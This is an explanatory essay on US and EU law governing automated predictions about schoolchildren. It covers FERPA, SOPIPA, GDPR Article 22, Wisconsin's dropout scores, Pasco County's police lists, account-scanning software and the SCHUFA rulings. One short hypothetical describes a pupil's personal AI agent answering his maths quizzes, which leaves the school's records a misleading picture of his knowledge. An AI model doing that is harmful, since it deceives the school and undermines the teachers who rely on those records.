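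But the exception for school purposes is broad. It covers activities that a school or teacher usually directs, or that help to run the school, including teaching and administration. SOPIPA also expressly allows companies to use pupils' data for adaptive learning, in which software adjusts the work to each pupil. A profile that combines the girl's marks, absences and late-night logins would be lawful if its purpose was to choose her mathematics group. SOPIPA doesn't require the profile to be accurate, or a teacher to check it before the school acts on it.

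Some states add duties for schools. Illinois requires schools to have a written agreement with each company that receives pupils' data, and to publish a list of those companies and the data they receive. An Illinois parent can therefore learn of a vendor that wouldn't appear on FERPA's list of disclosures. Such laws make it easier to find out about profiling, but they leave the decision about a pupil's mathematics group to the school.

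### Federal guidance on AI in schools

The Department's main recent guidance on AI, a letter of 22 July 2025, encourages schools to use AI. AALRR's *Dear Colleague Letter Issued by U.S. Department of Education* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that school districts may spend existing federal grants on AI if they follow the law that governs each grant. The letter says educators should lead the use of AI and schools should protect pupils' data, but it adds no procedure for challenging a prediction.

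Klein (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools*, that the administration had scrapped more than 100 of the Department's guidance documents, including one on AI bias. Federal laws against discrimination still apply to schools, but schools have less official advice on applying them to software.

Venzke considers FERPA an important foundation but not a comprehensive set of rules for AI. States have partly filled the gap. He counted nearly two dozen with guidance on AI in schools and two, Ohio and Tennessee, that require schools to adopt policies. He warned that AI used for decisions such as course placement could produce unfair or discriminatory results, or rely on invented information. The EU's AI Act classifies several uses of AI in education as high-risk.

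Teachers' unions have also negotiated with AI companies over student privacy. In September, *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) reported that Microsoft had accepted a national union's rules for data contracts. Anthropic reached a student privacy agreement with teachers' unions in November, according to *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026). Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, said she hoped the safeguards would one day be "embedded in law". For now, they don't bind companies that haven't agreed to them.

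### The school agent's memory, logs and predictions

Suppose the girl attends an American public school that rents the school agent from a software company. FERPA has no category for an agent's memory or logs, so their status as education records depends on whether they relate directly to her and whether the school, or the company acting for it, maintains them.

| Item | Is it an education record? | Reason |
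|---|---|---|
| Her marks, attendance and homework logs | Yes | The school or its vendor stores them under her name |
| Her new timetable | Yes | The Department lists pupils' course schedules as education records |
| A saved prediction that she will fail | Very probably | It is about her, and the agent can retrieve it months later |
| A log of the files the agent read and the changes it made for her | Probably, if the company keeps it | It shows how the school treated her |
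| Text the model generates while working and the system then discards | Probably not | Like a score called out in class, nobody keeps it |
| The email to her parents | Disputed | At least one court has required schools to file an email before it counts, while the ACLU's reading is broader |

FERPA's definition of education records includes records maintained by someone acting for the school, so the company can't avoid the law by keeping the agent's memory on its own servers. The exemption for a teacher's private notes covers only records made by school staff, so it doesn't apply to the agent's notes. If the agent copies a teacher's private notes into a memory that other staff can search, the copy is probably an education record even if the original isn't.

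FERPA sets no general period for keeping records, so a company could delete the agent's logs after 30 days, before parents ask to see them. But a school may not destroy a record while a request to inspect it is pending. Because the school has up to 45 days to respond, it would have to suspend automatic deletion as soon as parents asked.

Even with the full log, her parents would have trouble challenging the prediction. Her passing wouldn't disprove a 70 per cent chance of failing, since three in ten pupils with that score should pass. The school could also treat the prediction, like a grade, as a judgement that parents can't challenge under FERPA. The parents' better argument is that the record is misleading because the agent counted medical appointments as truancy. The school might then correct the attendance data, but FERPA wouldn't require it to run the prediction again. If the school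 kept the old prediction, the parents could add a statement to the record, but this would help her only if the agent or a teacher read it along with the score.

Under FERPA, the school directly controls the agent if its contract governs how the company uses and maintains the records. But the agent chose which files to open and which group to put the student in, and the deputy head may not have known that it would look at her attendance. The school can therefore meet FERPA's test even though no member of staff controlled the decision.

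The duty to limit access is more useful here, because it requires the school to use reasonable methods to limit school officials, including the company, to the records they need. If the agent could open the counsellor's notes on every pupil because one pupil's marks had dropped, the school would struggle to show it had met this duty. The school could give the agent access only to marks and attendance, and require a member of staff to approve access to anything more sensitive. This would also make the agent's predictions less intrusive, although FERPA regulates only the access.

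FERPA allows the email to the girl's parents because they are entitled to see her records. An email that compared her with a named classmate would also disclose the classmate's information. An agent that wrote to a doctor or the police would need consent or an exception, such as the one for emergencies. A teacher who overhears a threat can generally report it, because FERPA doesn't cover what staff learn by personal observation. If an agent finds the same threat in a pupil's file, the information comes from a record, so the school would have to decide that the emergency exception applied before the agent could report it.

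The session with the counsellor may involve a companion law, the Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment. In August the Department told schools that they need parental consent for mental health screenings and surveys (Modan, 2026, *Mental health screenings, surveys require parental consent, Education Department says*). It reasoned that pupils may feel pressure to complete them. A questionnaire about the girl's mood would therefore need her parents' consent. But the agent could estimate her mood from her late-night logins without asking her anything. The Amendment also covers an "analysis, or evaluation" that reveals a pupil's psychological problems, so her parents could argue that it applies to the estimate. That argument is untested, and the consent rule applies only to required activities in programmes with Department funding.

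### When a pupil's own agent logs in

The 15-year-old with the personal agent could give it his school website password so that it can track his homework. The agent would see his marks, absences and teachers' comments, and could save them alongside what it has inferred about his sleep and mood.

FERPA barely restricts a pupil from sharing his school records with an AI agent, because the school may show him those records without a parent's consent, and what he then does with them isn't a disclosure by the school. The agent's maker doesn't become a school official, so FERPA doesn't require it to stay under the school's control or limit how it reuses the records. SOPIPA doesn't protect the records either, because it excludes general-audience services, even those that pupils can enter with a school login. A company that neither law covers could therefore receive marks that a homework company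 couldn't use for advertising.

The school must use reasonable methods to confirm the identity of anyone who receives records. Cole mentions a related rule that a school may treat a student ID number as public directory information only if nobody can use it to open records without something else, such as a password "known or possessed only by the authorized user". Once the boy shares his password, the password alone no longer shows whether he or the agent has logged in.

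If the school knows about the practice, it can ban shared passwords, require a code from the pupil's phone at each login or tell the agent's maker to stop. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company had violated federal computer crime law by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though Facebook users had given it permission. A school could make a similar argument.

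The school could also offer outside agents an official connection that shows only homework deadlines. This would be safer than a shared password, but the school would be choosing to give a company access to pupils' records, so it would need parents' written consent or a contract that made the company a school official. A company that sells its agent to the boy for his own use would struggle to show that it was doing the school's work.

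An agent with his password can also mislead the school about him. If it answers his math quizzes, the gradebook will accurately show the marks on his account, but those marks will be poor evidence of what he knows. A school agent that reads them may predict that he needs no help. His parents could ask the school to amend the record as misleading, but first they would have to find out that he hadn't done the work.

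## What happened when schools and police acted on predictions about pupils

American schools and police have acted on predictions about pupils for more than a decade, using software much simpler than an AI agent. Wisconsin scored pupils on their chances of finishing high school. A sheriff in Florida listed children his office considered likely to become criminals. Many school districts now pay companies to scan pupils' accounts for signs of self-harm or violence.

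### Wisconsin's dropout scores

Wisconsin's education department launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. The system scored each pupil in the middle grades from 0 to 100 on their chance of graduating from high school on time. A score of 60 meant that about 60 per cent of very similar pupils in earlier years had graduated on time, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*. The system used the previous year's attendance, suspensions, changes of school and test results, along with the pupil's school and demographic details such as race, gender and family income.

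It then sorted pupils into three categories around a cut-off of 78.5. A pupil was "high risk" if her score was below the cut-off even after the software added a margin of error, usually about three points. A pupil with a score of 70 therefore went into the high-risk group although the system predicted that she would probably graduate. That makes sense if counsellors use the label only to decide whose file to read first, but a teacher could easily take it as a forecast of failure.

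The most thorough evaluation, *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023), compared the scores of about 215,000 eighth-graders with what happened to them later. Nearly 97 per cent of low-risk pupils graduated on time, against 83 per cent of moderate-risk pupils and just under 70 per cent of high-risk pupils. The system therefore ranked pupils well, but most of those it labelled high risk still graduated on time. It labelled about 11 per cent of pupils high risk. In a year group of 65,000, that is roughly 7,000 pupils, of whom well over 4,000 would graduate on time.

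An internal state analysis in 2021 found that the system's false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black pupils than for white pupils. Journalists who investigated the system concluded that it didn't work and might be worsening teachers' views of pupils of colour (The Markup, *We're Not Living a Predicted Life*, 2023).

Perdomo and colleagues found what seems to be the opposite bias. Among pupils whose real chance of graduating was 80 per cent, white pupils had scores of around 35 and non-white pupils had scores of around 60. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would have reached these white pupils before non-white pupils who were equally likely to drop out.

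Both findings can be true if the state's figure is the share of eventual graduates whom the system had flagged. In 2019–20, 94 per cent of white pupils and 75 per cent of Black pupils graduated on time. A much larger share of Black pupils would therefore have scored below the cut-off, including many who went on to graduate. The system could label too many successful Black pupils as high risk and still rank non-white pupils who needed help behind white pupils whose need was no greater.

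### Whether the warnings helped

Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design to test whether the high-risk label itself made a difference. Pupils just above and just below a cut-off are nearly identical, so a sudden jump in graduation rates at that point is probably an effect of the label. Among about 1,900 pupils near the line between moderate and high risk, they estimated that the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by about 5 percentage points. That would be a large effect, roughly equal to the gap between a below-average Wisconsin school and a clearly above-average one. But the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −2 to 12 points, so the label may have had no effect. The method also provides little evidence about pupils far from the line, such as one with a score of 20.

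The researchers also tested whether the state needed individual scores. They trained one model on everything known about each pupil and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and local incomes. They then looked at the 11 per cent of pupils each model rated least likely to graduate. In the first model's group, 61 per cent graduated, compared with 68 per cent in the second's. Extra tutoring that raised a pupil's chances by five percentage points would do about as much good in either group. The simpler model would miss struggling pupils in strong schools, and it works in Wisconsin partly because the state's districts are so segregated by income. Where it works, schools have a weaker case for keeping predictions about every child.

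In October 2023 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction stopped providing the scores. In a letter to districts, it said it wanted to explore tools that met the current needs of staff and pupils, and it didn't mention race or accuracy. In August 2026 the department still described the system's future on its website as under evaluation.

Counsellors in Wisconsin mainly used the scores to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first. They were free to ignore the scores, and no score automatically moved a pupil. One pupil who had attended schools in Milwaukee told The Markup they were surprised that "an algorithm using race to predict our future was even a thing". Families had a right to inspect records under FERPA, but it was little use to those who hadn't heard of the scores.

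Studies of other warning systems have found similarly modest effects. A federal trial in 2014 covered 73 schools, about half of which introduced a warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence but no fewer suspensions or low grades. *Early Warning for Whom?* (Canbolat, 2024) studied a system in Pasco County, Florida, that alerted staff when a pupil had missed seven days of school and again at 18. The Strategic Data Project's *Do Early Warning Systems Work?* reports that the alerts had no overall effect on attendance. Among better-off pupils at the 18-day threshold, they cut chronic absence from 5.9 to 4.0 per cent. Poorer pupils didn't benefit, and staff pointed to unstable housing, illness in the family and younger siblings who needed care.

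### Pasco County's two lists

The county sheriff's office also had access to Pasco's school data. It kept separate lists of schoolchildren and of people with criminal records, with different consequences for each.

In November 2020 the Tampa Bay Times revealed that the Pasco County Sheriff's Office in Florida kept a list of 420 schoolchildren, drawn from schools with more than 30,000 pupils in total. The office combined the school district's early-warning data on grades, attendance and behaviour with state child-welfare files and its own police records, and rated children in 16 categories. One D on a report card, three absences in a quarter or witnessing violence at home was enough for an "at risk" rating. The office's intelligence manual described the aim as finding children who could "fall into a life of crime".

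The office didn't tell the children or their parents, and the schools superintendent didn't know that the office was using school data this way. The office said the list helped deputies stationed in schools to offer mentoring and resources, citing fishing trips and clothes for children in need as examples. But the manual also encouraged those deputies to use their relationships with pupils to gather information for investigations.

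The second list, of "prolific offenders", led to most of the documented home visits. According to the Tampa Bay Times' *Targeted*, an algorithm gave people points for each arrest, even if prosecutors dropped the charges, and for being a suspect. Analysts then picked about 100 names by hand. Deputies made more than 12,500 checks on people the programme had targeted. At least one in ten of those people were under 18. Deputies went to one 15-year-old's home at least 21 times in about four months. His only charges concerned stolen motorised bicycles, and he already had a probation officer. Deputies also fined families for things like missing house numbers, and fined one teenager's mother $2,500 for keeping chickens.

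People could have stopped this at several points, since analysts chose the names and deputies made the visits. But former officers described strong pressure to continue. Deputies who made too few checks could lose special assignments or be posted far from home. One corporal who objected said a supervisor threatened to demote him. Human involvement is a weak safeguard if the people involved can be punished for disagreeing with the list.

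### What FERPA and the lawsuit achieved

FERPA allowed the schools to treat the deputies stationed there as school officials and show them the records they needed for that work. It didn't allow the deputies to pass those records to the rest of the sheriff's office, according to Student Privacy Compass' *The Trouble With Pasco County's Predictive Policing Program*. The emergency exception didn't cover the sharing either, because the data flowed continuously without any specific threat. On this analysis, FERPA already prohibited much of the arrangement, but the prohibition had little effect until reporters found out about the arrangement.

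The US Department of Education opened an investigation in April 2021, which the Future of Privacy Forum welcomed in *U.S. Department of Education Opens an Investigation into Pasco County’s Predictive Policing*. The Department doesn't appear to have published a result. In May 2021, the school board approved a new agreement that ended the school deputies' access to grades, attendance, discipline records and the early-warning system. An analyst and the sheriff's crime centre kept some access to assess threats and handle emergencies, and staff had to log what they looked at and why.

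The sheriff denied that his office had ever used grades, attendance or discipline to label a child a future criminal, but this is hard to reconcile with his office's manual. He made the denial in the joint statement announcing the change, Pasco County Schools' *Pasco Schools and Sheriff’s Office Update Agreement Regarding Information Sharing is Approved* (2021).

In March 2021, four residents brought a constitutional case, Taylor v. Nocco, over the list of prolific offenders. The judge dismissed a claim of unequal treatment but let the other claims proceed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Taylor v. Nocco*. The sheriff's office settled in December 2024, just before trial. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), an account from the residents' law firm, reports that the office admitted violating three constitutional protections. Deputies had gone beyond what an ordinary visitor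 may do at someone's front door, interfered with family relationships and infringed people's liberty without due process. The office promised never to restart the programme, and the federal court can enforce that promise. The settlement was worth $105,000, according to 101.5 Vibe's *Pasco County Sheriff’s Office Settles Predictive Policing Case*.

These residents could sue because deputies had come to their homes. The 420 schoolchildren were in a much weaker position because FERPA doesn't let families sue, and most of their families had no way to learn that their child was on the list. Parents who filed public records requests were unsuccessful. According to Southern Legal Counsel, a Florida appeals court has since ruled that the office broke state law by withholding documents about its predictive policing programme from a civil rights group.

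### Why alarms about rare events are mostly false

David Kennedy, a criminologist whose work the sheriff's manual cited, told the Tampa Bay Times that the office's method would flag a large number of children, most of whom would never get into serious trouble. Even accurate models have this problem when the event they predict is rare.

Suppose a district has 20,000 pupils, and 20 of them will seriously hurt themselves or someone else this year. A model that flags 90 per cent of those 20 and 5 per cent of everyone else will flag 18 pupils correctly and 999 wrongly. Fewer than 2 per cent of its alerts are correct, although it classifies 95 per cent of all pupils correctly.

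If a share *b* of pupils is affected, and the model flags a share *s* of them and a share *f* of the rest, then the share of alerts that are correct is *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*). The next table uses the same model and varies only *b*.

| Pupils affected, out of 20,000 | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (1 in 10) | 1,800 | 900 | 67% |
| 200 (1 in 100) | 180 | 990 | 15% |
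| 20 (1 in 1,000) | 18 | 999 | 2% |

Late graduation in Wisconsin is closest to the first row, since about one pupil in ten doesn't graduate on time. Wisconsin's system still mostly flagged pupils who went on to graduate on time, because it was less accurate than this imaginary model and had a generous cut-off for flagging pupils. Serious violence by a pupil is far rarer. Even if the model's false alarm rate fell from 5 to 1 per cent, it would still produce about 200 false alerts for 18 correct ones in the last row.

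Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after an alert. Many parents would accept 200 unnecessary conversations with a counsellor if these helped the school reach 18 children in danger, but they would probably feel differently about 200 visits from the police.

### Software that scans pupils' accounts

Companies such as Gaggle scan what pupils write and store in their school accounts. When the software detects a possible sign of self-harm, violence, bullying or nudity, a reviewer at the company normally checks it before alerting the school. These alerts go to school officials and sometimes to the police, whereas distress alerts in consumer chatbots can go to a parent.

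Vendors keep their false alarm rates largely private, so the best figures come from individual districts. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues, including over 200 set off by homework, according to an Associated Press analysis published by Fortune (2025). That is a much lower share of false alarms than in the last row of the table, partly because reviewers remove some before the school sees them. Officials could also count any real worry about a pupil as an issue, which is far more common than an imminent suicide attempt or attack. The figures don't measure how many pupils in danger the software missed.

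In one year, nearly 2,200 pupils in Vancouver, Washington, about a tenth of the district, were the subject of an alert, according to Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, a repost of a news investigation. At one arts school, the share was about one in four. One girl there had to see the principal because she had written a short story with a mildly violent scene. A counsellor at another school defended even the false alarms because they gave her a reason to meet pupils she might not otherwise have met.

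Some alerts have much harsher consequences. Police in Tennessee arrested a 13-year-old girl over a comment she had made online. Her mother called the comment "wrong" and "stupid" but clearly not a threat, and blamed software that picked up words without their context. A court put the girl under house arrest for eight weeks, ordered a psychological evaluation and sent her to an alternative school for 20 days, according to WUSF (2025). Gaggle's chief executive said the school hadn't used the system properly and he wished the incident had been "a teachable moment". But Tennessee law requires schools to report threats of mass violence to the police immediately, so staff have little discretion to treat a bad joke as a lesson. In Polk County, Florida, about 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations for mental health examinations.

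People made the final decisions in these cases, but software sometimes acts before a person decides. In Lawrence, software removed photography pupils' pictures from their accounts after wrongly detecting nudity, and some pupils could prove the mistake only because they had kept copies.

Educators say that alerts have saved lives by revealing early signs of self-harm or threats. That is plausible, since even in Lawrence there were about 400 alerts that staff didn't dismiss, and one prevented suicide would matter more than many awkward meetings. But alert counts don't show how many of those pupils would have come to harm, or whether a friend or teacher would have noticed anyway. Value the Markets' *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance* found no independent research showing that the software makes schools safer. A fair test would compare similar districts with and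 without it, and count harm caused by police involvement as well as harm prevented.

Monitoring also creates records that can leak. Officials in Vancouver accidentally gave reporters links to screenshots in which pupils had written about suicide attempts, and the links worked without a password. Gaggle has since changed its system so that links require a login after 72 hours. It leaves them open until then so that emergency contacts can respond quickly at night.

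FERPA does little to protect pupils from the scanning itself, because a school can usually treat the vendor as a school official. Pupils in Lawrence instead sued their district in federal court in August 2025 on constitutional grounds, seeking damages. They allege that the district searches and seizes all pupils' expression "without any suspicion" of wrongdoing, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court*. If they win, a school might need a specific reason before searching a pupil's account, which would rule out the kind of scanning that Gaggle sells.

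### Why an agent's predictions would be harder to check

The school agent moves the 12-year-old to a different group before any teacher has seen the prediction. Counsellors in Wisconsin and analysts and deputies in Pasco had time to disagree with a score. They didn't always use that time well, but the agent would leave no time at all, much as happened when a formula set many pupils' exam grades in England in 2020.

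The school would also find it harder to measure whether the agent helped. If the girl passes mathematics after moving groups, the school can't tell whether the move worked or she would have passed anyway. Researchers could study this in Wisconsin because every pupil had a score and the cut-off was fixed, so they could compare pupils on either side of it. An agent that reads different files for different pupils and decides case by case what counts as falling behind has no fixed cut-off for such a comparison. To measure its effect, the school would have to plan a trial before switching it on, for example by letting the agent act for a randomly chosen half of the pupils it flags and leaving the other half to their teachers.

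## The right not to be subject to solely automated decisions: GDPR Article 22

Counsellors in Wisconsin could disregard a dropout score because it had no effect on a pupil until someone acted on it. Article 22 of the GDPR requires similar human involvement in the most serious decisions, with some exceptions. The UK has since replaced its version with a looser rule, and the European Commission has proposed rewriting the article, but the original wording still applies in the EU.

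In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's highest court held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle (CJEU, 2023). Although the article calls this protection a "right", it binds an organisation whether or not anyone invokes it. This particularly helps children, because a 12-year-old is unlikely to know that software has made a decision about her, let alone write to her school to object.

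### What counts as a decision, and how serious it must be

Article 22 applies only to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and either has a legal effect on the person or affects them "similarly significantly". The GDPR doesn't define "decision". The CJEU reads the word broadly, relying partly on Recital 71 in the GDPR's preamble, which says that a decision "may include a measure". The recital's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. On this reading, a change to a pupil's timetable is plainly a decision.

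A legal effect changes someone's rights or status, as when software cancels a contract or refuses child benefit. Similarly significant effects are harder to identify. The main guidance comes from the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national regulators that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) replaced in 2018. The factors in its guidelines include whether a decision can significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether the effect lasts, and whether it excludes the person from something. The guidelines give university admission as an example. Seeing an ordinary advertisement for clothes usually doesn't have a serious enough effect, even if software chose who would see it.

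A decision that hardly matters to most people can be significant for a vulnerable person. The ICO applied this idea to children in guidance on the UK's earlier version of the article, suggesting that profiling could have a similarly significant effect if it influenced a child to eat badly and damaged her health. It also advised companies to check advertising standards, because using a profile to sell a product to a child is more likely to count as significant if the rules already ban advertisements for that product in children's media.

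### Exceptions and safeguards

An organisation may still let software decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person concerned, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. Regulators interpret "necessary" narrowly, so a business can't rely on the contract exception if a less intrusive method would work just as well. An employer with tens of thousands of applications, for example, may need software to produce a shortlist. Laws that authorise automated decisions often concern fraud or tax evasion.

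Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must itself contain safeguards. The CJEU held that these include the same three rights, along with sound statistical methods, steps to reduce errors and protection against discrimination.

Under these safeguards, a person intervenes after the software has decided. A decision falls outside Article 22 if a person is meaningfully involved before it is made. Without that earlier involvement, a pupil could spend several weeks in the wrong class while her parents wait for someone to review the case.

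Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. An organisation may let software base a significant decision on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Both cases require suitable safeguards. The organisation also has to tell people that it makes decisions this way and give them meaningful information about the logic and the likely consequences. The ICO adds that a child must be able to understand this information, and that the procedure for challenging a decision should be easy for the child to use.

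### Whether Article 22 bans automated decisions about children

Recital 71 says that such a measure "should not concern a child", but Article 22 doesn't mention children. The European Commission's original 2012 proposal also had this sentence in its preamble and no matching rule in the article. Lawyers have variously read the sentence as a ban on such decisions, a strong presumption against them, or guidance only.

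The case for a ban is that Recital 71's statement that such a measure "should not concern a child" contains no exceptions and would add little if organisations could treat children like adults. Recital 38 also says that children merit specific protection, particularly when companies use their data to build profiles. The main difficulty is that recitals aren't binding. The CJEU has held since the 1990s, for example in Nilsson (1998), that a preamble can't justify departing from the provisions themselves. A ban would depart from Article 22, whose exceptions apply to any person, by removing them for everyone under 18. It could also harm children, for instance by stopping a service from automatically suspending a 15-year-old's account when it detects that a stranger has taken it over.

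If Recital 71's sentence about children is only guidance, an organisation can use Article 22's exceptions for children as long as it adapts the safeguards to their age. This reading fits the wording of the article, but it fits less well with the CJEU's use of the recital in the SCHUFA case. The court held that a law authorising automated decisions must include duties to use sound statistics and prevent discrimination, even though those duties appear in the recital and not in Article 22. It would be odd to give that part of the recital so much weight and the sentence about children almost none. However, the case didn't involve a child, and the court listed the exceptions without discussing whether they apply to children.

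Regulators read the recital as a presumption against such decisions about children. The Working Party did not consider it an absolute prohibition, but recommended that organisations, as a rule, not rely on the article's exceptions to justify these decisions. It accepted that some might be necessary, for example to protect a child's welfare. The ICO similarly wrote that this kind of processing "should not be the norm". This is the most persuasive of the three readings, because it gives the recital some effect without rewriting the article. But regulators' guidelines don't bind courts, and these contain little about which decisions, apart from those that protect a child's welfare, would justify an exception.

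More detailed guidance may come, since the EDPB announced in January 2026 that it would draft guidelines on children's data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board announced guidelines on the processing of children’s data*. The EDPB's *Data Protection Day 2026* (2026) calls protecting children's data a strategic priority. The Board has published documents on narrower subjects, including a statement on age assurance, but doesn't appear to have issued the general guidelines yet. The Working Party's guidelines, which the Board adopted as its own in 2018, therefore remain the main European text on automated decisions about children.

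### Whether a child or a parent can consent

Article 22 refers to the explicit consent of the "data subject", the person the data is about. For a decision about a pupil, the data subject is the pupil. The article doesn't specify whether a parent can consent on the pupil's behalf. The ICO's guidance lists explicit consent as an exception for children but doesn't specify who should give it.

Article 8 sets the age at which children can consent to an online service's use of their data. It doesn't mention explicit consent to automated decisions, and it doesn't cover a school's decisions about its own pupils.

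The most natural reading is that a parent can consent for a young child, as with most of the child's other legal rights, and that an older child can consent if she understands what she is agreeing to. National law on parental responsibility and children's capacity would determine the details. An online service would be wise to treat the Article 8 age as a minimum, since it would be strange if a 14-year-old who couldn't agree to the collection of her data could agree to let software make serious decisions with it. Reaching that age wouldn't be enough by itself, because a teenager may understand that an app records his spending without understanding that it could use those records to refuse him something.

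Consent is especially weak in schools because it must be freely given. In 2019 the Swedish data protection authority fined a school board 200,000 kronor, then roughly €19,000, for using facial recognition to record the attendance of 22 pupils. The school had obtained consent, but the regulator held that the consent was invalid because pupils depend on their school. A school that asked parents to accept automated decisions about teaching groups would face the same objection. Its case would be stronger if a teacher made the decision whenever a family refused, and refusing had no effect on how the school treated the child.

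### When a score is itself the decision: SCHUFA

SCHUFA calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a German woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it was calculated, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

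That argument would have left OQ without an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA wouldn't have owed her one because it had decided nothing, and the lender couldn't have given her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU avoided this by treating the score itself as a decision when the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

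A score that one company sends to another is not obviously a decision, as a Verfassungsblog (2023) commentary on the ruling noted. The court's answer depended heavily on the German court's findings about lenders' behaviour, and the ruling sets no percentage above which reliance on a score counts as strong. The result might be different if a bank overruled one in four low scores.

The ruling concerns credit agencies, but its reasoning could apply to education. If a company sold universities a score predicting which applicants would drop out, and the universities rejected nearly everyone with a low score, the company would probably be making decisions under Article 22, even if an admissions officer signed every letter. Wisconsin's scores would have been harder to bring under the ruling, because counsellors mainly used them to decide whose file to read first.

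The ruling adds less when a school buys software and remains the controller, because the school is then already responsible for both the score and the move. The school can also use its contract to make the company explain the calculation. But it can't safely call the score a mere recommendation if its staff almost always follow it.

### When human involvement is meaningful

The CJEU said little about the word "solely" in the SCHUFA case, because nobody disputed that software produced the scores. Under the Working Party's guidelines, the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply a computer's results without influencing them, the decision is still solely automated, whatever the organisation calls it.

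A reviewer needs enough information, authority and time to reject the software's proposal. In a school, a deputy head who sees only a name, a score and an "approve" button lacks the information, and a new teacher may lack the authority. Pasco's deputies could in theory have objected to the sheriff's list, but it is doubtful that they were free to, because they were threatened with losing good assignments. Nobody can assess a pupil's work, attendance and circumstances in ten seconds. A school can show that its review is real by recording what the reviewer read and how often they rejected a proposal. A low rejection rate may simply mean that the software is right most of the time, but a school that has never rejected a proposal should expect to be asked why.

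The best-known cases about this test involve Uber drivers. In 2023 an appeals court in Amsterdam considered Uber's dismissal of drivers for suspected fraud. Uber said a specialist team of employees had made the decisions. The court found that the employees' involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't shown what they knew or how they had assessed the drivers.

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 over events between 2018 and 2022. Complaints from 171 French drivers led to the investigation (EDPB, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The French regulator, CNIL, which worked on the case, cited the "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions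 (*Automated decisions*, 2026). Uber has appealed, and told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

The regulator applied Article 22 to temporary suspensions as well as permanent ones, because a driver earns nothing through Uber while their account is blocked. If that interpretation survives the appeal, a school couldn't defend an automated decision merely by saying it can reverse it later, because the test would be what the pupil lost in the meantime.

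### What explanation a person is owed: Dun & Bradstreet Austria

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as too weak. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. A second court, which had to enforce that finding, asked the CJEU what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her.

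According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's summary of its ruling, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because few people could learn anything from it. It may help to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill.

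A company can't refuse a customer access to information simply by claiming a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the customer's interests against the company's and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would reveal a trade secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a rule.

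German courts have since had to apply these principles to SCHUFA. Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, described four cases pending at Germany's top civil court about how much SCHUFA must reveal about how a score was produced. In October 2026, the court rejected SCHUFA's blanket claim of trade secrecy and held that the agency must explain how it weighs each type of data (Rijo, 2026, *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*). The judges also criticised six appeal courts for demanding too much proof from consumers. An appeal court in Dresden must now rehear the four cases, so it is not yet settled exactly how detailed the explanations must be.

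A good explanation for a pupil might be that her average quiz mark fell from 72 to 51 in five weeks, that she missed three Mondays, and that without the absences the software would have kept her in her group. Her parents could see at once that she had missed those days to visit the orthodontist. FERPA gives American parents access to the record of a prediction, but no comparable right to learn how the software reached it.

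### England's exam grades in 2020

The largest test of automated decisions about pupils came when the pandemic closed schools. In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams in England, including A-levels, which pupils usually take at 18 and universities use for admission. Teachers instead estimated the grade each pupil would have achieved and ranked the pupils in each subject.

Ofqual, England's exam regulator, expected the teachers' grades to be generous overall. It was right about that. When the teachers' grades eventually counted, the share of A-level entries with an A or A* rose from about a quarter in 2019 to nearly two-fifths. To prevent this, Ofqual designed a standardisation model that relied mainly on each school's past results. For each grade in a subject, the model estimated the share of a school's pupils who should receive it:

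*P* = *C* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

*C* is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade in recent years. The model used pupils' earlier exam results to predict how many of this year's pupils would get the grade (*q*) and how many of the previous years' pupils would have got it (*p*). If this year's pupils had stronger earlier results, the school's share went up. The last term, *r*, is the proportion of pupils whose earlier results were available, so the adjustment was smaller when data was missing.

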